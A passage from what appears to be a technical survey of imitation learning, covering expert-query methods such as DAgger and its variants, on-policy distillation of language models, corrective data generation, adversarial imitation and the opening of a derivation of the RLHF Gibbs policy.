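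The theorem assumes the true model is on the list. For the learner to imitate the expert reliably, α must also be much smaller than w, because the chance of ever discarding the true model is at most α/w. The designer has to guess w, and a cautious guess makes the bound very large. Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem in which an expert recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The list had about half a million models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all models start with equal weight, the bound is about 10⁵⁰. In practice, the learner asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. It asked in about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

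The method also guarantees that an event that would be very unlikely with the expert in control stays unlikely with the learner in control, provided the true model is never discarded. This safety guarantee is numerically weak, because the bound on the event's probability under the learner falls only with the cube of a logarithm as the event becomes rarer under the expert.

### Confident and wrong

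A learner that asks for help only when it detects trouble will not ask about mistakes it does not detect. In the cloth-folding test, LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because the robot did not ask for help when its action was far from the human's. The same problem caused three of SafeDAgger's eight failures. In the ring-and-peg simulation, with help available, LazyDAgger's trained robot failed in 9 of 20 runs and SafeDAgger's in 3, though in some of these runs the robot may have asked for help and then run out of time. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20, but a version without the novelty test failed in 8.

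More training may not correct a predictor that wrongly marks a state as safe. SafeDAgger adds only the states that its predictor marks as unsafe to its training data, so the expert never labels the misjudged state and the next predictor gets no direct evidence of the error.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. In the fork-in-the-road example, no recording shows the exit from the bad road, so every network may drive past it. The networks would then agree, and the learner would not ask the expert. TubeDAgger would detect that the car was on the wrong road, but it cannot detect a wrong action until the state has changed. When a car at the edge of a cliff starts to turn the wrong way, it is still inside the tube, so the learner does not yet ask for help.

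Reward-DAgger can catch mistakes the learner is confident about because its signal does not come from the learner. But it reacts only after progress has stalled or reversed, which is too late if the coding agent has just deleted the only copy of a project. Its developers advise caution in high-risk settings for the same reason.

Cohen and colleagues' learner avoids the problem only if its list contains the true model. Suppose an expert turns left on working days and right on public holidays, and no model on the list uses the calendar. After enough working days, every remaining model predicts left with near certainty. On the first holiday, the learner almost certainly turns left without asking. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unrealistic to assume the list contains the true model of a real expert.

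The learner can partly remedy this by asking some questions at random, whatever its confidence, but this is a slow way to find rare mistakes. If a coding agent makes one confident mistake in 1,000 turns and the expert checks a random 1% of turns, finding one takes 1,000 checks on average, spread over 2,000 runs of 50 turns. Random checks are better for measuring how far to trust the rule for when to ask. If the expert checks 300 random turns in which the agent did not ask and finds no mistake, the error rate in such turns is probably below 1%.

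## Can a stronger model answer in the expert's place?

A person who answers only the most useful questions still has to be available. A language model can answer at any hour, and labelling 100,000 turns takes only computing time. It can also give the probability it assigns to each token the learner wrote, which no person can do.

### Scoring each token

In on-policy distillation the student does the writing and the teacher only reads. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company, describes a simple version:

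1. The student writes a response, and the program stores the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the response once and returns the probability it would have given to each of those tokens in the same place.
3. Each token gets a score, log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores likelier and tokens with negative scores less likely.

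Suppose the coding agent has written "The bug is in the" and there are only three ways to continue:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| parser | 60% | 10% | ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 |
| lexer | 30% | 80% | ln(0.8/0.3) = +0.98 |
| tests | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If the student writes "parser", the update lowers the probability of that word. The average score over the words the student might write is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.3 × 0.98 = −0.78. Without the minus sign, this is the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which training is meant to reduce to 0. It is called "reverse" because the average is over the student's choices, not the teacher's.

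Like DAgger, this method trains on states the student reaches itself, but its feedback is less specific. DAgger's expert would have supplied the word "lexer", while the score only shows that "parser" was a poor choice. Reinforcement learning on test results gives even less information, since it returns one number for the whole run.

In Thinking Machines' example of a scored response, the student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was also wrong, but it got no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

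### From GKD to Qwen3

The idea predates the current models. In 2023, the GKD method trained students on an adjustable mix of recorded text and text they generated themselves, and the MiniLLM method introduced the reverse KL as the loss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this line of work back to DAgger.

The argument for the reverse KL applies to students too small to copy everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher splits its probability between two good ways of solving a problem. The forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and penalizes the student for missing either, so a small student spreads its probability over both and does neither well. The reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so the student can settle on one. However, the student then gets scores only for what it writes. If it never writes "lexer",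 it can't learn from its scores that the word was a good choice. Thinking Machines therefore fine-tune the student on a teacher's outputs first.

Alibaba's Qwen team published the comparison that made the method popular. All three rows are for the same small student, tested on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs | 55.0% | not reported |
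| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher, which somebody has to have done already.

Thinking Machines got a similar result with their own setup. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60%, and distillation on about 77,000 more brought it to 70%. They estimate that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation as the distillation step, or 30 times if the teacher's 2 million outputs also had to be generated. These ratios are rough because they come from extrapolating a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

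### Several teachers, one student

By 2026, developers were using the method more to combine several specialists than to shrink a large model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one model. It compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because scores based only on the token the student wrote vary so much that training often becomes unstable. In the parser example, the single-token score is −1.79, +0.98 or 0 depending on which token the student writes, while the full comparison gives 0.78 every time. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every teacher's probabilities would take too much space. *DeepSeek-V4* instead stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

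Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2-Flash model in a similar way. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, tested the method under controlled conditions on a 30-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from the same starting model, then compared ways of combining their skills in a single model. On a scale where 0 is the starting model's level and 1 is the specialists' level, on-policy distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on all three fields at once scored 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs scored 0.82.

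Fine-tuning trailed distillation mostly in software engineering, where it closed 65% of the gap to the specialist and distillation closed 95%. On instruction following, fine-tuning did slightly better. Software tasks are by far the longest of the three kinds of task, so compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the software difference is only 23 tasks out of 500, each attempted once.

Training with a stronger teacher can make a student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model from a different family. The student scored 54.5% on the 2026 AIME before training. The specialist raised that score to 65.3%, but the stronger model lowered it to 51.6%, and to below 1% when the loss used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. At the start of training, the student's divergence from the stronger model was about five times its divergence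 from the specialist, so the stronger model assigned low probability to much of what the student wrote, whether or not it was wrong. Thinking Machines found a milder effect, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher working slightly better for their student than a 32-billion-parameter one.

A student can improve for more than one round with teachers of the same origin. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the combined model and distilled again, which raised the score from 0.94 to 0.99.

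### DAgger for coding agents

Li and colleagues have the teacher write its own next turn instead of scoring the student's. They run five rounds of 512 tasks each. As in the original DAgger, they choose at random whether the teacher or the student acts at each turn, and they train the student on the teacher's answer in every state reached.

The method differs from the original DAgger in two ways. First, each round trains only on a fresh batch, so despite the name no data is aggregated, and the Follow-the-Leader guarantee does not carry over. Second, the teacher keeps most of the control. It takes 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from then on, whereas the theory requires its average share to approach zero. In a 50-turn run at 60%, the student acts about 20 times and has a 1% chance of taking all of any given five consecutive turns, so the data contains few long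 stretches of the student acting without the teacher.

Li and colleagues keep the teacher involved because weak students seldom solve tasks alone. The untrained models solved 11.2% and 7.7% of the test tasks, so much of early on-policy distillation consists of scoring runs that have already failed. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student trained with DAgger solved 20% of a 100-task test set, and the one trained with distillation solved 13%.

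The full results are for SWE-bench Verified, an old benchmark that is useful here only for comparing training methods that start from the same model. Li and colleagues used 466 of its tasks.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
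| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beats distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger. Each score has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, so neither lead would be convincing alone, but the methods rank in the same order at both sizes. The reinforcement-learning row is not a fair comparison because that method trained on a different and much smaller set of 293 tasks. Fine-tuning also had less training data in this table (684 runs). But when Li and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of samples, the fine-tuned 4B student peaked at 20% on the 100-task set, while the DAgger-trained one reached 26%.

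They also measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's on the student's own runs. With fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under fine-tuning is an example of covariate shift, because the student was still learning the teacher's runs while drifting away from the teacher on its own.

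Producing the labels takes a lot of compute, because the teacher has to write 128,000 turns for five rounds of 512 runs at 50 turns each. On-policy distillation would only need the teacher to read those 2,560 runs.

### Letting the teacher finish

Lauffer and colleagues use the teacher more sparingly, in a method they call on-policy expert corrections:

1. The student starts the task.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the teacher takes over with the student's whole history in front of it, and works until the end.
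3. Tests check the result, and the program throws away every run that fails.
4. The student trains on the teacher's turns only.

Writing a DAgger label at every turn means running the teacher on a new history each time. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) points out that handing over to the teacher requires only one such run. The handover also produces a finished patch that tests can check, which a single DAgger label does not. However, the method loses DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because the teacher's actions again determine the states after the handover.

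Before training anything, the team measured how far students drift from the expert. Two students that had already learned from the expert's recordings attempted ten tasks, as did the expert, with 50 runs per model. The researchers used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into a vector, then compared the students' vectors with the expert's. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Separate batches of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout, so the growth is not just runs spreading out over time. However, the measure does not distinguish mistakes from different but sensible approaches.

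On SWE-bench Verified, a 7-billion-parameter student trained with corrections solved 14% more tasks than one trained on the expert's complete runs. For a 32-billion-parameter student, the relative gain was 13%. It solved about 39% of the 500 tasks instead of 34%, a difference of 23 tasks. Half of the training data were still ordinary expert runs, because a mixture worked better than corrections alone. Training on the mixture of 1,922 runs also beat training on 3,000 expert runs, which reached 36%.

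The details of step 4 mattered as much as the corrections. When the 32B student also trained on its own turns from the successful runs, it scored 31.8% instead of 40.0%, barely above its starting point of 31.2%. A run can pass the tests even if some of its turns are bad. In some successful runs, the agent had read the same file piece by piece more than 20 times in a row, and the student learned to do the same. Such runs made up only 3.6% of the 32B data, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points.

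Lauffer and colleagues also report that late handovers help more than early ones. The evidence is thin, because the scores for early, middle and late handovers were 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, all close to the student's starting score.

### When the teacher's probabilities are hidden

The expert for the 32B student was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A closed model was sufficient because the method uses only the text the expert writes, as does DAgger-style mixing. Only the usual form of on-policy distillation is ruled out, because it needs the expert's probabilities for tokens the student chose.

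When the teacher's token probabilities are unavailable, the usual fallback is to fine-tune on its responses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why distillation then reduces to this. The teacher's distribution shrinks to the one token it wrote, so the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. But the states also come from the teacher's responses instead of the student's, which brings back covariate shift.

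Another way is to let the student write complete responses and judge them against the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines this class of methods by the requirement that the feedback concern what the current student writes. In one such method, which *SODA* (2026) describes, a second network learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, and the student trains to raise its own score. Such a judgement covers the whole response, so it gives little information about where the student went wrong.

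Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, keep the token-level feedback. The student writes, and at each state it reaches, the teacher supplies one or more samples of what it would have written next. The loss is

−log(student's probability of the teacher's token)

averaged over the teacher's samples. In the parser example the teacher would write "lexer" four times out of five, for a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 each time. Over many samples, the average approaches the value that the full probabilities would give (1.24 here). This is the forward cross-entropy, and it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the student's own states, or DAgger with an expert who answers at random in the right proportions.

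Agrawal and colleagues would prefer this loss even if the probabilities were visible. They prove that a small step on the reverse KL can make the student worse although the teacher is better. Their proof uses a choice of three answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, show the effect for an idealised update with a step size of 0.1:

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward step |
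|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 12.4% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 54.2% | 55% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 40% | 33.3% | 31% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.395 | 0.415 |

The student gives the mediocre answer six times as often as the teacher, so the reverse KL step sharply lowers that answer's probability. The lost probability goes to the other two answers. The excellent answer's probability grows by about a quarter and the bad one's by about a ninth, but the bad one starts three times as large, so it gains more percentage points (3.3 against 2.4). The forward KL step moves every probability a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, which must raise the student's average reward if the teacher's is higher.

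It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so a student that can match it would end at 0.55 with either loss. The guarantee for the forward loss also assumes that the states stay fixed during the step and that the student is flexible enough to move straight towards the teacher. A small student may not be that flexible, and the reverse KL was meant for that case.

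Agrawal and colleagues also object to how most projects calculate the update. The score for a token usually reflects only the disagreement between student and teacher at that token, so an early choice that leads to trouble 20 tokens later isn't penalized for it if they disagreed little about that choice. Agrawal and colleagues add the later disagreement to each earlier token's score, and prove on a two-step problem that leaving it out can trap the student at a reward of 1/3 when 2/5 is possible. Thinking Machines also tried counting future tokens but saw no improvement.

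### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the error log from a failed test or a worked solution. The student answers a question without this information, and the teacher then assigns token probabilities at each point in that answer. If the student wrote that the crash happened in the "parser" but the log shows it happened in the lexer, the teacher gives "parser" a low probability at that point. Training moves the student towards what the model would have written with the extra information.

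The extra information can be easy to get. Agrawal and colleagues tested three kinds. On science questions, the information was one of the model's own correct answers to the same question. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 76.1% over four subjects after five hours of training. SDPO, an earlier self-distillation method that uses the reverse KL, averaged 73.0%, and the better of two versions of reinforcement learning averaged 71.1%. On programming problems, where the information was error logs, their method scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and reinforcement learning 40.5%.

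The last test used 738 mathematics problems so hard that the base model almost never solved them. Reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward, so the model's performance did not change. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made it worse on most benchmarks. Self-distillation with the solutions in the teacher's prompt improved it, and on the 2025 AIME the new method beat the next best by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter student and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

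These comparisons changed both the loss and the treatment of later tokens, so they cannot show which change helped. They also don't directly test closed teachers, because a model that teaches itself has access to all of its own probabilities.

Self-distillation fails if the informed copy is no better than the uninformed one, for instance because the model cannot interpret the error log. A copy that can see the solution might also favour jumping to the answer, and a student that learned this would state results without any basis for them.

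### When the teacher is wrong

All of these methods make the student more like the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher alone solved 684 of 2,338 training tasks (29%). Their DAgger runs only had to end in a valid patch, not one that passed the tests, so many of the labels must come from runs in which the teacher was on its way to failing. The students improved anyway, presumably because most turns in a failed run are still sensible.

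A teacher that is good in general can also be poor where the student needs it. Song and Zheng warn that a language model's probabilities may become unreliable after a badly confused passage, because it has rarely seen such text either, so copying them could do harm. This is one more reason to fine-tune a weak student first, or to let the teacher take some of the turns.

Thinking Machines call the reverse KL "unhackable" because a student can only get a good score by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. A learned reward model doesn't have this protection. But the reverse KL measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, so a student with a perfect score also makes all of the teacher's mistakes. The advice to choose a teacher from the student's own model family makes this worse, because related models are likely to share mistakes, and where they agree on one,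 the score is 0 and the student learns nothing.

No person judged the teacher's answers in any of these experiments. Unit tests and contest solutions provided an outside check, at least on the final scores. No similar check exists for medical advice or contract summaries, so an expert would have to read a random sample of the teacher's answers. This takes far less time than writing them all, but it still requires a human expert.

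## What can recorded demonstrations do on their own?

If neither the expert nor a stronger model can answer questions, the learner must learn from recordings and any other available resources, such as a simulator or data from other policies. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes by what the learner needs.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Do the recordings cover the states the learner reaches? | What the learner needs |
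|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Recordings |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, even if rarely | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | The expert |

Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so in the easy regime the learner copies the expert exactly and has no errors to compound. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that with limited data and continuous actions, the learner can fail badly even in this regime.

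### Choosing which mistakes to make

In the Goldilocks regime the learner must make some mistakes, but it can make them where they matter least. In self-driving, for example, a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while, so a learner that sees its own last action can predict most of the driver's actions by repeating it. But once this learner brakes by mistake, it keeps repeating that action and the car stays stopped.

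Suppose the moments when a stopped car should start moving make up 1% of the expert's states but 20% of the current learner's. The class of policies offers two choices:

| Policy | Error rate when it is time to go | Error rate elsewhere | Average over the expert's states | Average over the current learner's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats the last action | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.1% |
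| Watches the traffic light | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Behaviour cloning picks the first policy. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, instead weights each recorded example by how common its state is in the learner's runs relative to the expert's. The moments of starting get a weight of 20 and all others about 0.8, so training picks the second policy. ALICE needs no new answers from the expert and uses the simulator only to find which states the learner visits. Since a new policy visits different states, ALICE recalculates the weights in rounds, much as DAgger collects new answers in rounds.

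Let C be the largest of these weights, here 20. Cloning's extra cost is at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. ALICE's bound is μH(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated weights. Large weights make the estimate fragile, because ten of 1,000 examples would carry a fifth of the total weight. If the driver never stopped in the recordings, there would be no examples to weight.

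No experiment yet shows ALICE beating cloning. Spencer and colleagues found that cloning left almost no room for improvement on the standard benchmarks, scoring 5,349 on Walker2d from 25 recorded runs, compared with the expert's 5,496. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy and speculate that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime.

The boundary of the hard regime is also less strict than the table suggests. Spencer and colleagues analyse an older method, FAIL, which trains the learner to reach the states the expert would reach next, whatever actions that takes. FAIL can work even when the recordings don't cover the learner's states, but only if the learner can recover from every mistake in one step. If recovery takes k steps, FAIL's performance gap with the expert can grow like H²ε again, while DAgger's grows like kHε.

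### If the expert can still make recordings

An expert who demonstrates under added noise also records how to recover, but somebody has to decide how much noise to add. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, fit it to the learner's own errors:

1. The expert records a few runs, and the learner trains on them.
2. The program compares the learner's actions with the expert's on recorded states.
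3. It sets the noise to match the size and direction of the differences, and scales it up if the learner will probably do worse on its own.
4. The expert records more runs with this noise, and the learner trains on everything.

If a robot arm mostly errs sideways, for example, the noise mostly pushes it sideways.

Four people used DART to teach a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. Cloning succeeded 49% of the time. Adding noise with three times the measured variance raised the success rate to 79%, but six times the measured variance raised it to 72%.

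DART also avoids running a half-trained policy. On a simulated humanoid, it performed as well as DAgger, and the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during recording. The policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert.

The assumption most likely to fail is that noise doesn't change what the expert intends to do. A person compensating for a jittery control may overcorrect, and Laskey and colleagues suspect that their demonstrators could not handle the stronger noise.

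Random noise also differs from a consistent mistake. If nobody corrects the course, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step typically moves a robot about 0.7 off course in 50 steps, because the pushes partly cancel. A learner that steers 0.1 too far left at every step ends up 5 off course. Scaling up the noise makes up only part of that difference.

### Making corrections from old recordings

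Given a model of how the system moves, a learner can generate new examples from existing recordings. Suppose a cart at position x moves to x' = x + a when it takes action a, and the expert moves it from 1.0 to 0.5 with a = −0.5. From 1.1, the cart would need a = −0.6 to reach the same place. The pair (1.1, −0.6) is a corrective label, which teaches the learner to return to the expert's path from a state the expert never visited.

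Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, create such labels without being given the rule for how the system moves:

1. Fit a model of the system to the expert's recordings, with a penalty for abrupt changes in its predictions.
2. Take a recorded step and change its action slightly, here from −0.5 to −0.6.
3. Use the model to find the starting state from which the changed action leads to the same next state. The correct model gives 1.1.
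4. Discard the label if this state is too far from the recorded one. Otherwise add it to the data for cloning.

The model may be wrong even if it fits every recording. Suppose the expert always halves the cart's position, so that a = −0.5x. The recordings then cannot separate the effect of the action from the effect of the position, and all three of these models fit perfectly:

| Model | Prediction for the recorded step | Starting state paired with −0.6 | Where −0.6 really leads from there |
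|---|---|---|---|
| x' = x + a (correct) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| x' = 1.5x + 2a | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| x' = 0.25x − 0.5a | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last model reverses the effect of the action. For a cart at 0.8, its label is a move of −0.6, when −0.3 would have brought the cart to 0.5, so the learner overshoots by 0.3. All three models are smooth, so the penalty for abrupt changes does not rule out the bad ones.

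Staying close to the recordings limits the damage. If the solution in step 3 is exact, Ke and colleagues prove that

model's error at the label ≤ K_A · |change in action| + (1 + K_S) · |distance from the recorded state|

where K_A and K_S measure how strongly the real system's movement depends on the action and the state. For the cart, K_A is 1 and K_S is 0. The last model's label changes the action by 0.1 and lies 0.2 from the recorded state, so the bound is 0.3, exactly the error it makes. Smaller changes give safer labels, but these labels only teach the learner to correct small deviations.

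Ke and colleagues tested CCIL and other methods on 14 simulated tasks, and CCIL did best on ten. With noise in the sensors and motors, CCIL raised cloning's score on Hopper from 1,984 to 2,631 and on Walker from 1,923 to 3,538. The experts scored 3,234 and 4,592 without noise. On Ant, a simpler method that adds noise to the training data did better than CCIL.

CCIL's continuity assumption is likely to fail first when objects touch. A tiny change in a gripper's position can determine whether it holds a cup, so a model fitted on one side of that boundary predicts poorly on the other. On a simulated pendulum that bounced back at certain angles, CCIL still beat cloning, but by less than on the ordinary pendulum. Ke and colleagues warn that corrective labels lead back to the expert's states but not necessarily to the goal, so a learner could keep returning to a few familiar states without finishing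 the task.

### Learned world models

Recent work applies the same idea to camera images. A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a series of actions. *XPACE* (2026) uses one to insert short detours into expert recordings. The gripper moves off course in a random direction for 8 or 16 steps and then returns, and the world model generates the images of this movement. The original video supplies everything before and after the detour, so the model's errors cannot build up over the rest of the task. A filter compares images from the detour with the recording and removes detours that do not return properly.

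*Ctrl-World* (2025) generates whole attempts at tasks by running a pretrained robot policy inside a world model, then trains the policy further on the attempts that succeeded. This raised the policy's success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7% to 83.4% without new demonstrations on a real robot.

The method depends on correctly judging which imagined attempts succeeded. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a generated video can show a successful grasp without the forces or contacts that would make it work. A policy trained on such a video could learn to try to lift a cup it has barely touched.

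Other methods restrict synthetic data for this reason. *Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* (2026) keeps its synthetic steps close to recorded data. *WorldSample* (2026) limits synthetic data according to the model's uncertainty and continues to collect real runs. Both use reinforcement learning, so they need a reward as well as demonstrations.

A world model can also replace the robot without replacing the expert. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a person still chooses every action, for example with a keyboard, and the model generates the resulting images.

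### Adding data from a worse policy

A single recording of a different action at 1.0 would rule out both wrong models of the cart. Such data can come from a policy much worse than the expert, because even a bad action shows how the system responds.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) combines a few expert actions with a million steps from a worse policy. Its method, MILO, fits several models of the environment to the larger set and trains a new policy inside them. MILO penalizes the policy for behaving differently from the expert and for entering states where the models' predictions differ. The second penalty is a form of pessimism, because it treats uncertain predictions as bad ones.

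The bound on MILO's extra cost has two parts:

8H² · (average model uncertainty in the expert's states) + 2H · √(log(2|F|/δ) / 2n)

Here |F| is the number of possible cost functions, n is the number of expert examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The first part approaches zero with enough extra data if the data cover the expert's states and actions. The second part grows only linearly with H.

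Experiments confirm how much coverage matters. In Chang and colleagues' original tests, the worse policies that supplied data earned between 25% and 66% of the expert's reward. They then repeated the tests with data from policies about half as good as those, and from random policies. The table shows MILO's scores, where 1 is the expert's level.

| Task | Original worse policy | Policy about half as good | Random policy |
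|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

On HalfCheetah, performance collapsed when the data came from the weaker policy, even with a million steps, presumably because that policy never ran the way the expert does.

MILO beat cloning on all five tasks with the original data, but the tests made cloning difficult. Because cloning can learn these tasks from a single complete run, the tests used small sets of separate expert actions, such as 100 for Humanoid.

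### Practising without the expert

A learner with a simulator or a robot can find out for itself where its mistakes lead. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turn this into a contest between two networks. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The learner performs the task.
2. A second network, the discriminator, trains to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's. Let D be the probability it gives that a particular state and action came from the learner.
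3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to lower the total of log D over a run.

If a state and action are three times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's, the ideal D is 0.75 and log D is −0.29. If the ratio is reversed, D is 0.25 and log D is −1.39. The policy is trained to minimise the total of log D over a whole run, so an action is also penalised if it leads to unfamiliar states later.

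After taking the wrong fork, the learner would receive large penalties for staying on the bad road, where the expert never goes. By trying different actions, it could find the exit and return to familiar states. With DAgger, the expert would have told it about the exit immediately.

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to maximise it. Ho and Ermon prove that these two stages together are equivalent to training a policy to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, and GAIL trains the policy to do this directly.

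On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Part of this difference may come from a weak implementation of cloning. Spencer and colleagues report that cloning did reasonably well in similar experiments with better optimisation and different networks, although their published results do not include the humanoid. On Reacher, a simulated arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

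GAIL becomes impractical when the learner can't practice much in the environment. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts by reinforcement learning with the true reward.

### Restarting from the expert's states

Practice can take a long time because the learner must find good behaviour by exploring from the start of the task. In the worst case, the number of interactions grows like |A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. With two actions and 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵ interactions.

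*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shortens the search by starting the learner in states from the expert's recordings. In a maze, the learner would practise from points along the right path, some of them close to the exit. For a given accuracy, and ignoring logarithms, the number of interactions needed in each round then grows only like H³|A|².

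However, a learner that restarts from the expert's states doesn't practise from the states its own early mistakes lead to, so its error can grow like H² again. A method called FILTER mixes restarts with ordinary runs. On four of five simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, FILTER learned good policies with less interaction than a version without restarts. The best restart rate was half the time for walking robots and every time in mazes.

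The weak point is the need to restart from any state. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can put a real robot back into the middle of a fall. Restarting is easier with a coding agent, because a program can often recreate turn 20 of a recorded run by repeating the earlier commands.

Practice also lets a learner allow for its own weaknesses. Swamy and colleagues describe a three-lane track where each step earns one point except in the bottom lane, which earns nothing, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner slips down one lane at step 2 in 10% of its 50-step runs and stays there. If it copies the expert's first step, it loses 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 points on average. Through practice, it can learn to move up a lane first, so that the slip only takes it back to the middle and loses no points.

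But the expert never moves up, so a discriminator that penalises every departure from the middle lane would discourage this solution. The learner benefits only if the reward functions it considers score the upper two lanes equally.

Developers can build a new expert if they have a simulator that can check success. *ExpertGen* (2026) starts from imperfect synthetic demonstrations with few recoveries from mistakes and uses reinforcement learning in simulation to produce a stronger policy. DAgger then queries that policy to train a robot that relies on cameras. The new expert can choose an action in any simulated state, but its training rewards success, so it may choose differently from the original demonstrator.

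### A state unlike any recorded

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug and finds a customer's password in a log file, which never happened in the expert's recordings. One expert would stop and report the password, while another would ignore it and finish fixing the bug. If the two experts act identically in every recorded situation, their recordings look the same.

Any method that works from those recordings must therefore treat both experts alike. If its policy reports the password with probability p, it matches the first expert with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. More computing power or a perfect simulator would not help, because the tests pass either way and neither would reveal which expert made the recordings.

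Methods that act in states the recordings don't cover rely on an assumption about what the expert would do there. CCIL assumes that the learner should return to the recorded path, and GAIL assumes that it should behave in ways that resemble the recordings. Both assumptions are sensible for a robot that has drifted a few centimetres, but much less reliable for an agent that has just deleted a customer's files, because carrying on as in the recordings could hide the damage.

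The learner may not need to know what the expert would have done if only the outcome matters and a program can check it. When the expert's judgement matters, somebody has to ask the expert or record cases that call for that judgement in advance. In the password example, one answer would distinguish the two experts.

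## What is the Gibbs policy, and how is it sampled?

When the recorded data are comparisons instead of demonstrations, a reward model can replace the unavailable annotators. The Gibbs policy is the policy that maximizes the expected reward from this model minus the KL penalty. Its formula is short, but sampling responses from it is hard.

### Deriving the formula

Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

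J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − η Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

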